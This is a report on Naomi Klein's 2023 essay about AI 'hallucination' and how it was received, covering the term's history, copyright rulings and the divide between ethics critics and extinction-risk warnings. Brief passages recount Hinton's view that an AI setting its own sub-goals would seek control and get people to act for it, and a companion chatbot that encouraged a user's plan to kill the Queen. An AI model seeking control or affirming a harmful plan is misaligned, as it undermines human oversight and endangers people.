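# How Naomi Klein's 2023 essay on AI was received, and where it stood in that year's AI risk debate

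## What Klein argued in May 2023 and the debate she entered

*AI machines aren’t ‘hallucinating’. But their makers are* is an essay on artificial intelligence by Naomi Klein, which *The Guardian* published on 8 May 2023, five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Technology executives were forecasting that AI would help to end poverty and reverse climate change, while some well-known researchers were warning of disaster. Klein wrote about the executives' forecasts. The industry says that a chatbot "hallucinates" when it makes something up, and she argued that the word fits the executives better.

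Klein wrote *No Logo* and *The Shock Doctrine* and is a professor of climate justice at the University of British Columbia. According to UBC's profile *Naomi Klein*, she studies what happens after large shocks such as economic crises and terror attacks, when power and wealth often concentrate quickly among elites.

### Generative AI and the word "hallucination"

Generative AI systems produce text, images or sound after training on large collections of human work. Those that produce text are called large language models. Developers first train these models on a vast quantity of writing to predict the next piece of a text, then train them further to answer questions and follow instructions. OpenAI built the chatbot ChatGPT on such a model. In *Human agency and the technoscientific dilemma*, Slaughter (2024) recalls that ChatGPT spread quickly and that writers, artists, lawyers and journalists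 suddenly had reason to worry about their future income.

Prediction partly explains the errors. A scholarly reference has a regular form, with surnames, a year, a title and a journal, and a model that has learned the form can fill it in whether or not the paper exists. *Hallucinating with AI* (2025) notes more generally that a text predictor does not assess whether its output is true. IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2023) describes a researcher who receives a request for a copy of a paper they never wrote. The person asking has almost certainly asked a chatbot for a list of the researcher's work, and the chatbot has supplied a plausible, even interesting, title. People had already coined a verb for this, as in "you've been chatgpted".

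Authors disagreed about what "hallucination" meant. *AI Hallucinations* (2024) collects definitions from academic and medical writing. Some authors compared the output with the system's training data, others compared it with a particular source, and others stressed how convincing the false answer sounded. One definition explicitly includes citations to works that do not exist. None of these definitions has much to do with the medical meaning, which is perceiving something that is not there.

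### From the word to the executives

Klein opened by questioning the word "hallucination". She quoted Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google and its parent company Alphabet, who had said that nobody in the field had yet solved the hallucination problem. She agreed with him, but asked why the errors weren't called "algorithmic junk" or "glitches" instead.

Klein argued that the word "hallucinate" lets the industry admit that chatbots get things wrong and advertise them at the same time, because a word normally used for people suggests that a chatbot has a mind. She thought this fed the sector's "most cherished mythology". Romero (2023), who quotes part of her argument in *AI's Greatest Lie*, explains this mythology as the belief that the companies are well on the way to building artificial agents at or beyond the human level, the next step in evolution.

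She then applied the word to the people who use it, writing that the chief executives and their admirers were the ones having "wild hallucinations", because they described a future that nothing in the present economy would bring about. IEEE Technology and Society Magazine describes these as hallucinations *about* generative AI, not *by* it. Klein picked out four such hallucinations.

One was that AI will solve the climate crisis. Klein traced the reasoning to Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and understood it to be that such problems persist because people are not clever enough to solve them. In a passage reproduced in the blog post *Links #3* (2023), she replied that highly qualified scientists had been telling governments for decades what to do: cut emissions, leave carbon in the ground, and deal with the overconsumption of the rich. On this view, a machine that supplies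 more knowledge does not help, because governments already have the knowledge they need. In *AI Builders and the Illusions they Promote*, a short summary of the essay, Murrell (2023) reports that Klein thought AI would probably make the crisis worse.

Another was that AI will bring wise government by helping politicians and officials make better choices. In Murrell's summary, that assumes people in power already base their decisions on the common good. Klein pointed instead to the record $70 million that the top technology companies had spent on lobbying in Washington the year before, which was more than the oil and gas sector had spent, according to her lines in the blog post *Klein on the climate crisis and AIs role*. She argued that this link between corporate money and policy had a great deal to do with why Google and Microsoft could release chatbots to the public.

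Klein also attacked the idea that the public can trust the technology giants "not to break the world". She based her distrust on how such companies grow, in a passage that Tuesday Club, a New Zealand newsletter, quotes at length. In her account, a company offers an attractive product free or nearly free for some years, and talks of connecting people or creating a town square. Once users depend on the product and competitors have gone bankrupt, the company brings in targeted advertisements, surveillance, police and military contracts, and rising subscription fees. Klein expected chatbots, which anyone could use for free in 2023, to follow the same pattern.

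The last promise was that machines would do the boring work and people would follow their passions. Klein thought this might come true in a society like the one in *Star Trek*, and that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, talked as if he lived in one. In the existing economy, a person whose job disappears loses an income, and Murrell adds in a summary of the essay that there is no safety net. Klein's list of people at risk included teachers, coders, translators, musicians and care workers.

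### The cover story

Klein offered "one hypothesis" to explain the promises she found so implausible. In the passage that Murrell quotes, she describes them as cover stories for what could be "the largest and most consequential theft in human history". She wrote that companies like Microsoft, Apple, Google, Meta and Amazon were seizing all the human knowledge that exists in digital form and walling it off inside products they own. Many of those products would then compete with the people whose work had trained them, and nobody had asked those people for permission. In her example from visual art, a company feeds living artists' pictures into an image generator such as Stable Diffusion or Dall-E 2, users ask it for imitations of those artists, and the artists get nothing.

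Klein was more careful about the law than some who quoted her. She wrote that the practice should not be legal, and noted that lawsuits would argue that it was already illegal, at least for copyrighted material. She wrote that the companies must know they were engaged in theft, "or at least that a strong case can be made that ...". Slaughter quotes the sentence without that qualification, which makes the accusation stronger than Klein's. Whether "theft" is the right word became one of the main disputes about the essay.

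Her evidence for the hypothesis was mostly precedent. Google had photographed streets and the outsides of homes from cars for Street View, its mapping service. By the time privacy lawsuits arrived, the service was so common and convenient that few courts outside Germany would step in. She compared this to Uber's treatment of the taxi industry and Airbnb's treatment of the rental market. In each case the company moved first, said that old rules did not cover new technology, and relied on courts and legislators to give up. These cases support the claim that technology companies have profited from acting before the law caught up. They are weaker support for the claim about the promises, since a company could take the same material without promising to fix the climate.

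The two halves of the argument also conflict somewhat, because people who hallucinate believe what they see, while people with a cover story know it is false. Klein described the executives both ways. The line beneath the essay's title describes them as "kidding themselves", while Tuesday Club quotes her as writing that their goal "never was to solve climate change". The best way to reconcile the two is through the question she asked, which was what function these stories serve in the culture. A story can draw attention away from a seizure of property whether or not the person telling it is sincere. But on that reading, the executives' state of mind, which gives the essay its title, doesn't matter much.

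### What she expected, and what she allowed

Klein's own forecast rested on her view of the economy. *tech ceos are hallucinating* (2023) reproduces the passage in which she says the present system exists to extract as much wealth and profit as possible from people and from nature. She thought AI in such a system, where a few companies already hold most of the power, was "much more likely" to become a tool of "further dispossession and despoilation" than to deliver any of the utopias.

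This is a claim about likelihood, and it concerns who owns the machines more than what they can do. It does not depend on AI failing. Klein did describe the software that would replace people's incomes as "glitchy code", but this is compatible with her claim, because an employer may well replace a good worker with a worse program if the program costs much less. A better program would only be more tempting. Later progress in AI therefore does not by itself refute her, although it does count against readers who took "glitchy" to be her main point.

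She also granted that generative AI could benefit humanity and other species as a research tool and a performer of tedious tasks, in lines that *Naomi Klein on AI's hallucinatory cover story* (2023) quotes. She said this would require a "vastly different economic and social order", one whose purpose was to meet human needs and protect the systems that support life. She gave this condition as her reason for rejecting the promises as they stood.

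Klein repeated this concession in an interview that the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the large AI companies, published in the run-up to the 2026 India AI Impact Summit. She said she could see good uses for AI in medical research, in making more efficient use of renewable energy and in reviving languages close to extinction. She tied these uses to smaller, better-kept datasets and public research funding, and contrasted them with the enormous data centres of what she called the "arms race" model. A government could meet those conditions without first replacing capitalism, so her later position is somewhat easier to act on than the one in the essay.

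### The spring of 2023

The essay belongs to a crowded few months, and their order matters for how to read it.

- **November 2022.** OpenAI releases ChatGPT.
- **March 2023.** The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation that works on large-scale risks from technology, publishes an open letter calling for a six-month halt to training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model (the "pause letter"). Akhil (2023), in *Future of Life Institute Newsletter*, brings it to more than 25,000 subscribers on 31 March. By the end of the month a group of AI ethics researchers, among them Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, has published a reply that turns attention to present harms.
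- **Early May 2023.** Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind current AI, leaves Google.
- **8 May 2023.** *The Guardian* publishes Klein's essay.
- **30 May 2023.** The Center for AI Safety, another non-profit, publishes a one-sentence warning that AI could cause human extinction (the "extinction statement"), with signatures from researchers and from the heads of AI companies. The weekly roundup *AI 14: A Very Good Sentence* takes its title from it.

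Klein's essay came 22 days before the extinction statement, so it cannot be a reply to it. The two are easy to connect in this way because both concern what the heads of AI companies say about the future. But Klein accused these executives of promising too much good. When several of them signed a warning of catastrophe three weeks later, they gave her critics and allies a subject she had not written about. Anyone who extends her argument to the statement has to add the premise that a frightening forecast can serve a company in the same way as a cheerful one.

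Hinton's departure from Google, however, came early enough for Klein to cite it. Tuesday Club reports that she described him as having just given up a senior post there to speak freely about the risks of a technology he had helped to create. The newsletter relays her account of one risk he had described to *The New York Times*, that people will "not be able to know what is true anymore". This worry about false text and images is close to the invented footnotes that open her essay. It differs from existential risk, the danger that AI causes human extinction or a comparably permanent loss of human control. Klein also wrote that an "avalanche of warnings and known risks" had not stopped Google and Microsoft from releasing their chatbots. She treated the warnings as evidence that the companies were reckless and had the political influence to get away with it.

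## How the essay was praised, cited and criticized

Responses to Klein's essay were mostly brief and friendly. They include letters to *The Guardian*, newsletters and blog posts from the weeks after publication, a French version, and some later scholarly and literary pieces. A general web search turns up no direct reply from Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru or anyone who signed the extinction statement, though one may exist.

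### Readers, bloggers and a French headline

Readers who wrote to *The Guardian* disagreed with one another. Terry Price accepted Klein's economic points but called her reading of the word "hallucinate" ideological. Dave Hunter agreed with her and asked for wider representation. Charles Rowe said the danger lay in the machines' lack of intelligence.

Romero took almost the opposite view to Price. In a newsletter published four days after the essay appeared, Romero admired how Klein turned the industry's word against it, compared her to a fencing master, and admitted to having used such humanizing terms too. Romero left readers to decide whether capitalism would make AI a tool of dispossession, then discussed the name "artificial intelligence", which Romero considers probably the least accurate name the field could have, and the reason for its success.

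Bloggers mostly quoted Klein and agreed with her. A few weeks before posting *tech ceos are hallucinating*, one blogger had asked what concrete benefit new technology brings, and thought the question went unanswered for most new products. *Klein on the climate crisis and AIs role* credits her with exploding the myths of "tech hypesters". These posts show that the essay reached people who already distrusted the industry, but they add little to the argument.

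*Courrier international*, a French weekly that republishes foreign journalism, ran a two-page version of the essay on 1 June 2023 under the title *Les IA organisent le plus grand pillage de l'histoire de l'humanité* ("AIs are organizing the greatest plunder in human history"). The new title moves the theft claim into the headline and drops Klein's "could be". It also makes the AI systems the plunderers, although Klein had accused the companies and objected to talking about software as if it had a mind.

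Academic authors have used different parts of the essay. Slaughter discusses its accusation of theft, while *IEEE Technology and Society Magazine* discusses its reversal of the term "hallucination". Klein's interview with the AI Now Institute, *Climate* (2026), appeared in a series the institute produced with the Aapti Institute and The Maybe. The invitation shows her standing among the industry's critics, but it is not a judgment on the 2023 essay.

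In July 2026 the news programme Democracy Now! shared a quotation attributed to Klein in a segment on the risks of AI, then discovered that an AI system had generated it. She corrected the record in the programme's *Digital Doppelgangers* and accused AI companies of trying to "monetize our identities". Quotations about AI attributed to Klein are therefore worth checking against her published work.

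### Where "hallucination" came from

The most developed criticism came from an admirer, Joshua Pearson, who teaches science fiction and media studies. In *Why “Hallucination”?* (2024), an essay for the *Los Angeles Review of Books*, Pearson called Klein's piece excellent and found it so satisfying that confirmation bias had to be involved. But Pearson objected that the essay seems to imply that because the word “hallucination” is very useful for making generative AI seem mysterious, this must have been a key reason the technology's developers adopted it. Pearson thinks this has the form of a conspiracy theory, because it credits the early researchers with remarkable foresight and cynicism.

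Klein did not quite say this. In the excerpt on her site, she writes that "architects and boosters of generative AI have settled on" the term, which suggests that they chose it over others, but not that they invented it. Some readers thought she was making a stronger claim. *AI Builders and the Illusions they Promote* reports her as believing that AI advocates chose the word to perpetuate a myth. Pearson is therefore responding to a claim that readers could easily take from Klein's phrasing, even if she never stated it.

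Pearson found the word "hallucination" in computing papers from decades before 2015, with two rather different meanings. A popular account of the word's history seemed to support the suspicion because it placed the origin later and close to the companies that now profit from the word. In that account, Ben Zimmer, a linguist at *The Wall Street Journal*, traced it to a 2015 blog post by Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, and a 2018 conference paper by researchers working with Google, who worried that even occasional hallucinations might make users lose trust in a translation system.

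In text processing, John Tait used the word "hallucination" in a 1982 report on automatic summarizing. FRUMP, an early text-parsing technique, sometimes found in a text the content it expected, regardless of what the text said, and Tait called this fault "the hallucination of matches". Much as people now complain about chatbots, Tait argued that a system that misreads a text completely and gives no sign of difficulty cannot be called robust, and would probably do better to produce nothing.

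In image processing, hallucination was the purpose of the program. Eric Mjolsness's 1985 thesis proposed a way to clean up fingerprint images so that computers could match them. The first step, which Mjolsness called "hallucination", was to build a network that produced clean, fingerprint-like patterns from random input. The second was to modify the network so that a smudged print produced a clean pattern close to the original. Simon Baker and Takeo Kanade did something similar with faces in 1999. Their algorithm added pixels to low-resolution pictures, and they described the added pixels as "in effect, hallucinated". It worked well on faces because it pushed every input towards a face-like pattern. Pearson found no direct citation of Mjolsness in their paper, and concludes that computer scientists coined the word more than once.

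Tait was using the term as a criticism 40 years before ChatGPT, so nobody invented it to sell chatbots. This history does not refute Klein's claim that the word now lets companies admit a defect while hinting at a mind. Pearson accepts that claim and calls the word a boon for hucksters.

It is less clear why companies kept the word once the public was listening. Engineers already used the term, so habit alone could explain it, but the word may also have helped with marketing. Papers from the 1980s can't show whether marketing played a part, though companies' internal discussions of vocabulary might. An experiment could also test whether people trust a chatbot more when told it "hallucinated" than when told it made an error.

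Researchers' usage counts somewhat against Klein. The 2023 definitions collected in *AI Hallucinations* mostly describe the output as false, incorrect or nonsensical, and one extends the word to content that sounds authoritative but is incomplete or biased. These researchers were naming a fault, so it is hard to see them as feeding a mythology. Klein's point fits public talk about chatbots better than it fits the technical literature.

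Pearson wants to return to the image-processing meaning of "hallucination", by which *everything* the system produces is hallucinated and some of it happens to be right. This also affects Klein's question of why people don't call the errors "glitches". If a chatbot produces true and false sentences by the same process, any special name for the false ones is misleading. But under Pearson's definition, a program that is right 99 times in 100 and one that is right half the time would both "hallucinate" everything, and users would still need a word for the difference.

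### Bullshit, non sequiturs and shared delusions

Pearson's preferred replacement for "hallucination" came from two biologists, Carl Bergstrom and Brandon Ogbunu, who had published *ChatGPT Isn't 'Hallucinating.' It's Bullshitting* in Undark in April 2023, a month before Klein's essay. They objected that hallucination is a false perception, and a language model perceives nothing. They thought "confabulation", the psychiatric term for unknowingly filling a gap in memory with something false, was better, but rejected it because it also implies a malfunction. When ChatGPT gives the population of Mars as 2.5 billion, they argued, it is doing what its makers designed it to do, which is produce something plausible. They took the term "bullshit" from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who distinguished bullshitters, who don't care what the truth is, from liars, who know the truth and lead people away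 from it.

This argument also counts against the words Klein suggested, because a glitch, like a hallucination, is a departure from normal working, and Bergstrom and Ogbunu expressly denied that chatbots are "glitching out". They are closer to Klein on responsibility. Bullshit seems to require an intention to persuade, which a chatbot may not have, but they answered that the intention can belong to the people who designed it to impress users without taking enough care to make it accurate. Klein also blamed the makers, but for their promises about the product rather than its design.

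The psychiatrist Søren Østergaard and Kristoffer Nielbo, who directs a humanities computing centre at Aarhus University, objected to the word "hallucination" on clinical grounds. According to *New article in Schizophrenia Bulletin*, the Center for Humanities Computing's summary of their paper, they found the word imprecise and potentially stigmatizing. They thought it unconstructive to criticize a term without offering another, so they asked OpenAI's GPT-3.5 for advice. They suggest labels such as "non sequitur" and "hasty generalization", which identify the kind of mistake the system made and could help developers find the cause. The worry about stigma applies to Klein at least as much as to the industry, because her title uses a psychiatric symptom as a reproach.

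Lucy Osler, a philosopher at the University of Exeter, has since applied the word "hallucination" to users. In *Hallucinating with AI*, Osler argues that people can develop false beliefs jointly with a chatbot when they rely on it to remember, plan or talk about their lives. The main example is Jaswant Singh Chail, who in December 2021 told an AI companion called Sarai that he was a trained assassin and meant to kill Queen Elizabeth II. Sarai assured him he was well trained and the plan was viable, and he went to Windsor Castle with a loaded crossbow. Osler says most of the examples are, strictly speaking, delusions, and uses "hallucination" as a loose umbrella term.

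Osler also reports an objection to the term "bullshit" that David Gunkel and Simon Coghlan raised in 2025. They argued that people who reject "hallucinate" because it treats software as human have chosen another word for something humans do. Osler suspects that no single metaphor is right and that each brings out something different. On that view, Klein's use of "hallucinate" is also legitimate if it helps people see what the executives are doing.

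### The theft claim in court

A substantial legal record now bears on Klein's claim that the companies were committing theft, although the judges and lawyers were not replying to her. The US cases depend mainly on fair use, a doctrine that allows some copying without permission, based on factors such as the copy's purpose and its effect on the market for the original.

The first US court to decide on fair use and AI training data ruled against the company that did the copying, a startup called Ross Intelligence. Ross had built a legal search tool with material derived from the headnotes in Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' legal research service. Judge Bibas granted Thomson Reuters partial summary judgment on 11 February 2025, according to the law firm Jenner & Block's *Court Decides that Use of Copyrighted Works in AI Training*.

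Two decisions on generative AI followed in June 2025. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup found that training a chatbot on copyrighted books was not illegal, but that Anthropic had wrongfully acquired millions of books from pirate websites. Another judge decided *Kadrey v. Meta* on different facts. EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records* stresses that each decision depended on the evidence in its own case. In May 2025, the US Copyright Office had similarly reported that some training uses may qualify as fair use and others may not.

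In July 2026 Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín approved a settlement in which Anthropic would pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a book, for more than 482,000 books, according to the Associated Press' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026). A lawyer for the authors called it the largest known copyright recovery in history. The settlement does not vindicate Klein, because the wrong Alsup had identified was how Anthropic got the books. On his reasoning, a company that acquired its copies lawfully could train on them without asking the authors, which is the practice Klein was attacking.

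Copyright owners gained stronger support on 29 September 2026, when the Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit upheld the decision against Ross in the Westlaw case. Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win* describes this as the first US appellate ruling on whether AI training can be fair use. Kevin Madigan (2026) makes the argument stated in his title, *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, for the Copyright Alliance, which represents rights holders. The judges stressed that this was not a generative AI case, but copyright lawyers expect litigants to test the reasoning in generative AI cases almost immediately, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*.

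US courts had still not settled the general question on 5 November 2026, according to *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (Lachlan Williams, 2026). The lawsuits Klein expected have come, and so far "theft" fits the pirated libraries much better than it does training. None of these rulings concerned image generators, which were her example.

### A similar phrase inside Microsoft

On 17 September 2026, a 92-page brief by news publishers suing OpenAI and Microsoft was released with most of its redactions removed. It opens by quoting Brent Hecht, Microsoft's director of applied science. Ana Maria Constantin (2026) reports in *'The largest theft of labor in human history'* that Hecht had called AI training perhaps the "largest theft of labor in human history" in an internal document. His phrase closely resembles Klein's "largest and most consequential theft", but that is not evidence that he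 had read her.

Some of the coverage overstated the remark. Jason Koebler (2026), in *‘Doom Loop’*, presented it as an executive's admission that the models were built on theft. Constantin points out that Hecht is a research scientist, not the chief executive or a board member. Hecht also qualified the remark with "perhaps". In another passage, Hecht predicted that millions of people "will soon consider" the use of their work an astonishing theft, which is a forecast of public opinion rather than an admission. The publishers' lawyers also selected the quotations, and the companies maintain that their training is fair use.

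Even so, the documents support Klein on what the companies knew, which was hard to check in 2023. They show that someone fairly senior at Microsoft saw how strong the case for calling it theft was. Koebler quotes a Microsoft document acknowledging that almost nobody intended their work for this use and that the people who made the work receive no compensation for it.

They also bear on her prediction that the products would compete with the people whose work had trained them. Constantin reports that, by Microsoft's own figures, its Copilot assistant cut clicks through to news sites by up to 94%. A company document called the result a "doom loop", in which the product damages the publishers whose work it needs. This evidence is about news and search, and doesn't show the same effect for painters or musicians.

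### Theft without copyright

A common objection to the word "theft" is that the owner of a copied text still has it. In the essay *AI and The Enclosure of the Scientific Commons*, the astronomer P. K. G. Williams (2026) offers a response drawn from the history of English farmland. Between about 1600 and 1800, landowners made private property of fields that villagers had long had rights to use. Williams sides with the historians who call this robbery, but grants that the villagers had been desperately poor and that some communities consented in the hope of sharing the gains.

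Klein's image of companies "walling off" human knowledge belongs to this tradition. Williams concedes that information differs from a field, because one person can use it without stopping another, but argues that AI companies turn a shared resource into private wealth while damaging the communities that maintain it, partly by flooding them with poor machine-made text. It would be a real loss if nobody had time to check the scientific literature, even with every paper still online. Williams says the issue is "emphatically not" copyright, since something legal may still be unjust. This is probably the best version of Klein's accusation, because it does not depend on how the courts rule.

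It is hard to choose a remedy for what Klein describes. Cory Doctorow, a novelist and critic of the technology companies, objects from the left to widening copyright, because creators can sign a new right away and publishers and studios often have more bargaining power. Williams notes that scholars have called the twentieth century's expansion of intellectual property a "second enclosure movement", though it plausibly helped some creators to make a living. The Anthropic settlement pays authors and publishers for certain books, but Klein was writing about all human knowledge in digital form, and most of the people who produced it have no book to claim for.

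## Klein, the AI ethics critics and the extinction warnings compared

Two years before Klein's essay, a group of researchers objected to the industry's habit of collecting as much text from the web as it could. They belong to the AI ethics critics, who study present harms and hold companies responsible for them. They and Klein agree on much, and their views differ from those of the scientists and executives who warned in 2023 that AI could end humanity.

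### The Stochastic Parrots paper

Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021), in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, asked whether language models were becoming too big. From existing research, they concluded that much of the environmental harm falls on people who gain little from the technology. They cite an estimate that a single training procedure emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, while an average person is responsible for about 5 tonnes a year. That procedure tested many designs for a translation model, so it was far from typical. Training BERT, a leading language model of the time, took about as much energy as a flight across America. But their question about fairness doesn't depend on the larger figure, because they asked why people in the Maldives, which rising seas may cover by 2100, should bear the environmental harm of English models when nobody builds similar ones for Dhivehi.

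They also disputed the idea that a huge sample of the web represents everyone. OpenAI trained its early model GPT-2 on pages that Reddit users had linked to, and 67% of Reddit's US users in a 2016 survey were men. The critics wanted developers to collect only as much text as they could properly document, so that someone could be held accountable for it.

The title refers to their claim that a language model strings together sequences of words according to how likely they are to combine, "without any reference to meaning: a stochastic parrot" ("stochastic" means governed by probability). Readers supply the meaning themselves because they are used to sentences coming from people. This can cause harm, as when Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after Facebook's software translated his "good morning" into Hebrew as "attack them".

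Gebru and her co-author Margaret Mitchell had worked at Google, and both say the company fired them, according to UW News' *Large computer language models carry environmental, social risks* (2021).

### The reply to the pause letter

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute cited the paper in the first footnote of its pause letter. Gebru, Bender, Mitchell and their co-author Angelina McMillan-Major published a reply on 31 March. Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research* quotes them agreeing with several of the letter's recommendations, including watermarks for synthetic media, which their own paper had raised. But they thought "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed the recommendations.

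Their main argument was about responsibility. People who hear about powerful digital minds may trust a chatbot too much, and may also blame the machine for what a company did with it. They wrote that accountability lies "not with the artifacts but with their builders", in a passage reproduced in Axbom (2023), *I also urge you to read this just-published message*. The *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, published by Gebru's research institute, DAIR, asked regulators to concentrate on transparency, accountability and preventing exploitative labour practices.

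This position appeals partly because governments can act on it immediately. A biased hiring system has an owner, identifiable victims and a record that an auditor can inspect. The organizers of FAccT, the main research conference on fairness and accountability in computing, said in a statement that the tools for safer technology already existed and that policymakers should use them. More than 250 members of their community signed the statement.

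Max Tegmark, the institute's president, answered that citing someone only means claiming their support for that sentence. The institute also said it recognized present harms, including discrimination, misinformation, concentrated economic power and damage to workers and the environment. So the two sides disagreed less about whether these harms exist than about which dangers should come first. Mitchell thought the letter set priorities that suited the institute's supporters. Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* reports that Bender criticized the letter on Twitter. She added that such hype helps the people building these systems to sell them, which is the premise missing from Klein's essay.

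Another researcher whose work the letter cited, Shiri Dori-Hacohen, fits neither side well. She had argued that AI already in use could make catastrophes such as nuclear war or climate change more likely, even without reaching human-level intelligence.

### What the two warnings said

The pause letter proposed that AI laboratories use a six-month halt to develop shared safety rules, which independent outside experts would audit. The letter's text, in Daily Nous' *A Petition to Pause Training of AI Systems* (2023), comes close to Klein's position when it says that "unelected tech leaders" must not decide whether to automate away all jobs, build nonhuman minds that might replace people, or risk losing control of civilization.

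The signatories included Elon Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, though some early signatures were fake, including one in the name of China's president, according to PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*. The Musk Foundation was the institute's largest listed donor in 2021, which encouraged suspicion that Musk wanted to slow his competitors. Tegmark called that idea hilarious and said Musk had no role in drafting the letter.

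The extinction statement was much shorter, and its signatories asked for much less. They said in one sentence that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other large risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The more than 350 signatories included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, and Geoffrey Hinton (Goudarzi, 2023). The sentence contains no call for a pause, law or deadline, so an executive could sign it without promising to do anything differently.

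### Why Hinton was worried

Hinton explained his reasons in PBS's *Geoffrey Hinton Warns of the “Existential Threat” of AI* (2023), an interview broadcast the day after Klein's essay appeared. For decades he had assumed that computer models would improve by becoming more like brains, but he had recently begun to suspect that they already learned better than brains do. Thousands of copies of one model can each study different data and then share what they have learned by copying their connection strengths. He estimated that the copies share trillions of bits a second, compared with hundreds for people talking to each other. He also said that ChatGPT had about a hundredth as many connections as a brain but knew thousands of times more than any one person.

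This is an argument that machines may become more intelligent than people, but concluding that they would take over requires a further step. In other interviews that month, Hinton argued that a system able to set its own sub-goals would soon find that more control helps with almost anything, and that it could get people to "pull levers" for it. Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with him, worried about something less deliberate. Humans have driven hundreds of species extinct, mostly by accident, and Bengio feared that humans could be next, according to pelayoarbues' notes on *Can Humanity Survive AI*.

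Hinton did not claim to know that any of this would happen. He compared predicting the future to looking into fog, and put the limit of what can be seen at about five years.

### Warning while building

Hinton and Bengio are scientists, while Altman and Hassabis run companies that sell the technology they warn about. An executive could have commercial reasons to talk about extinction, but these apply much less to Hinton, who had left his job at Google. But he also said that Google had behaved responsibly and that developers were the people most likely to work out how to control a superintelligent system.

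He also gave the clearest account of how someone can warn about a technology and still support building it. He agreed with Altman that companies would inevitably develop it because it has so many good uses, such as reading medical scans, designing better solar cells and understanding climate change. If so, abstaining would only leave the work to others. He also thought that nobody can learn to control these systems by speculating, so developers must run many small experiments as they go. He considered the pause "completely unrealistic", though possibly a good way to get media attention. He wanted safety's share of spending to rise from about 1% to something like half.

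The argument's weak point is the word "inevitably", because the executives who signed the extinction statement were among the few people who could have slowed development. The argument gives them a very convenient excuse for not trying.

Klein's essay also bears on the extinction warnings, because Hinton's case for continuing to develop AI relies partly on its help with climate change, the first promise she attacked. If she is right that governments already know what to do about emissions, that benefit is smaller than it sounds, and the case for accepting the danger is weaker. But she has since granted that AI could help with medical research and renewable energy, so her objection doesn't remove all the benefits.

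The AI industry was divided over the extinction warnings. Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the AI company Cohere, rejected them. The investor Marc Andreessen went further and listed "existential risk" among the enemies of progress.

### Hinton on Gebru

When Hinton left Google, a CNN interviewer asked him about Gebru's earlier criticism. In his answer, reported in West Hawaii Today (2023), he said her group's concerns were "rather different" from his and not "as existentially serious" as machines becoming more intelligent than people and taking over. He added that it was easier to voice concerns after leaving the company.

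The remark drew criticism. Mohammad Hosseini, a postdoctoral researcher at Northwestern University who wrote the article, replied that Gebru had been specific about the harms and had recommended remedies, while Hinton offered a vague prediction and doubted that anyone could solve the problem. Fortune (2023) reports that Mitchell was upset that Hinton had not spoken out at Google after Gebru lost her job. Meredith Whittaker, who says Google forced her out too, told Fast Company that the earliest and most concrete warnings had generally come from women, particularly women of colour, and had been easy to ignore. On the day Klein's essay appeared, Gebru and others published Free Press' *Open letter to News Media and Policy Makers* (2023), in which they complained that technology executives and their public relations departments had defined media coverage of the risks.

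Hinton was comparing the size of the possible harms, and he is right that extinction is worse than discrimination. But which harm to address first also depends on how likely each one is and whether anyone knows how to prevent it, and Hosseini's reply was largely about prevention. Hinton took present harms seriously too. A week later he called job losses and fake media "also severe", and proposed ten years in prison for making an AI video without labelling it.

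The ethics critics and Hinton had a more basic disagreement about whether language models can understand language. Bender and colleagues held that a system trained only on the form of language has no access to meaning. Hinton thought that completing a sentence very well requires understanding it, and was struck that a Google chatbot could explain why jokes were funny. If Hinton were right, the ethics critics' points about energy, bias and responsibility would still stand, but their confidence that a machine takeover is a fantasy would be much harder to defend.

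Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023), in *Views on AI aren't binary*, likewise think that a root difference between the two camps is how likely each considers uncontrollable AI. They also find that the camps support many of the same policies and agree that technology companies usually don't take responsibility seriously. They warn that two camps are too few to describe the range of opinion. Klein is a good example of this.

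### What Klein shares with the ethics critics, and what she adds

Klein agrees most closely with the ethics critics about language. Both think that describing software as if it had a mind misleads the public and protects the companies, and both distrust the concentration of power in a few firms. The March reply also criticized Klein's main target, promises of utopia, when it rejected a "fantasized AI-enabled utopia or apocalypse", but it was mainly an attack on a warning.

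Klein's criticism of training data overlaps only partly with that of Bender and colleagues, who were chiefly concerned with what the text contains, whom it leaves out and whether anyone has documented it. Klein was concerned with who made the text and who profits from it. A company could satisfy the paper's recommendations with a small, carefully documented collection of books and still, in Klein's terms, have stolen the books.

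Others had also brought climate into the discussion before Klein. She adds the argument that emissions continue because governments and companies profit from the present arrangement, and she applies the same explanation to AI. The ethics critics blame particular companies and practices, which regulation could change, while Klein blames an economic system that rewards those practices. She also offers a theory of what purpose the promises serve, which the March reply does not.

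Hinton came close to Klein's view on one point. He told PBS that AI could make the rich richer and the poor poorer, and that this would be the fault of "how we organize society" and not of AI. This is Klein's main concern, but Hinton treated it as separate from the problem that kept him giving interviews.

### Klein's position since 2023

In her 2026 AI Now Institute interview, Klein said more about how the industry works, describing a "three-legged stool" of technology companies, fossil fuel companies and the state. She said that solar power had become cheaper than gas and that the fossil fuel industry was panicking when data centres gave it a new market. She described governments as the remaining customers and called them "marks" who buy faulty products for fear of being left behind.

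Some of this is in tension with her argument in 2023, when she expected AI to take people's jobs. In the interview she says businesses are not getting the efficiencies that the companies promised. Employers can still dismiss people because of those promises, but a product that saves them little threatens jobs less than one that works.

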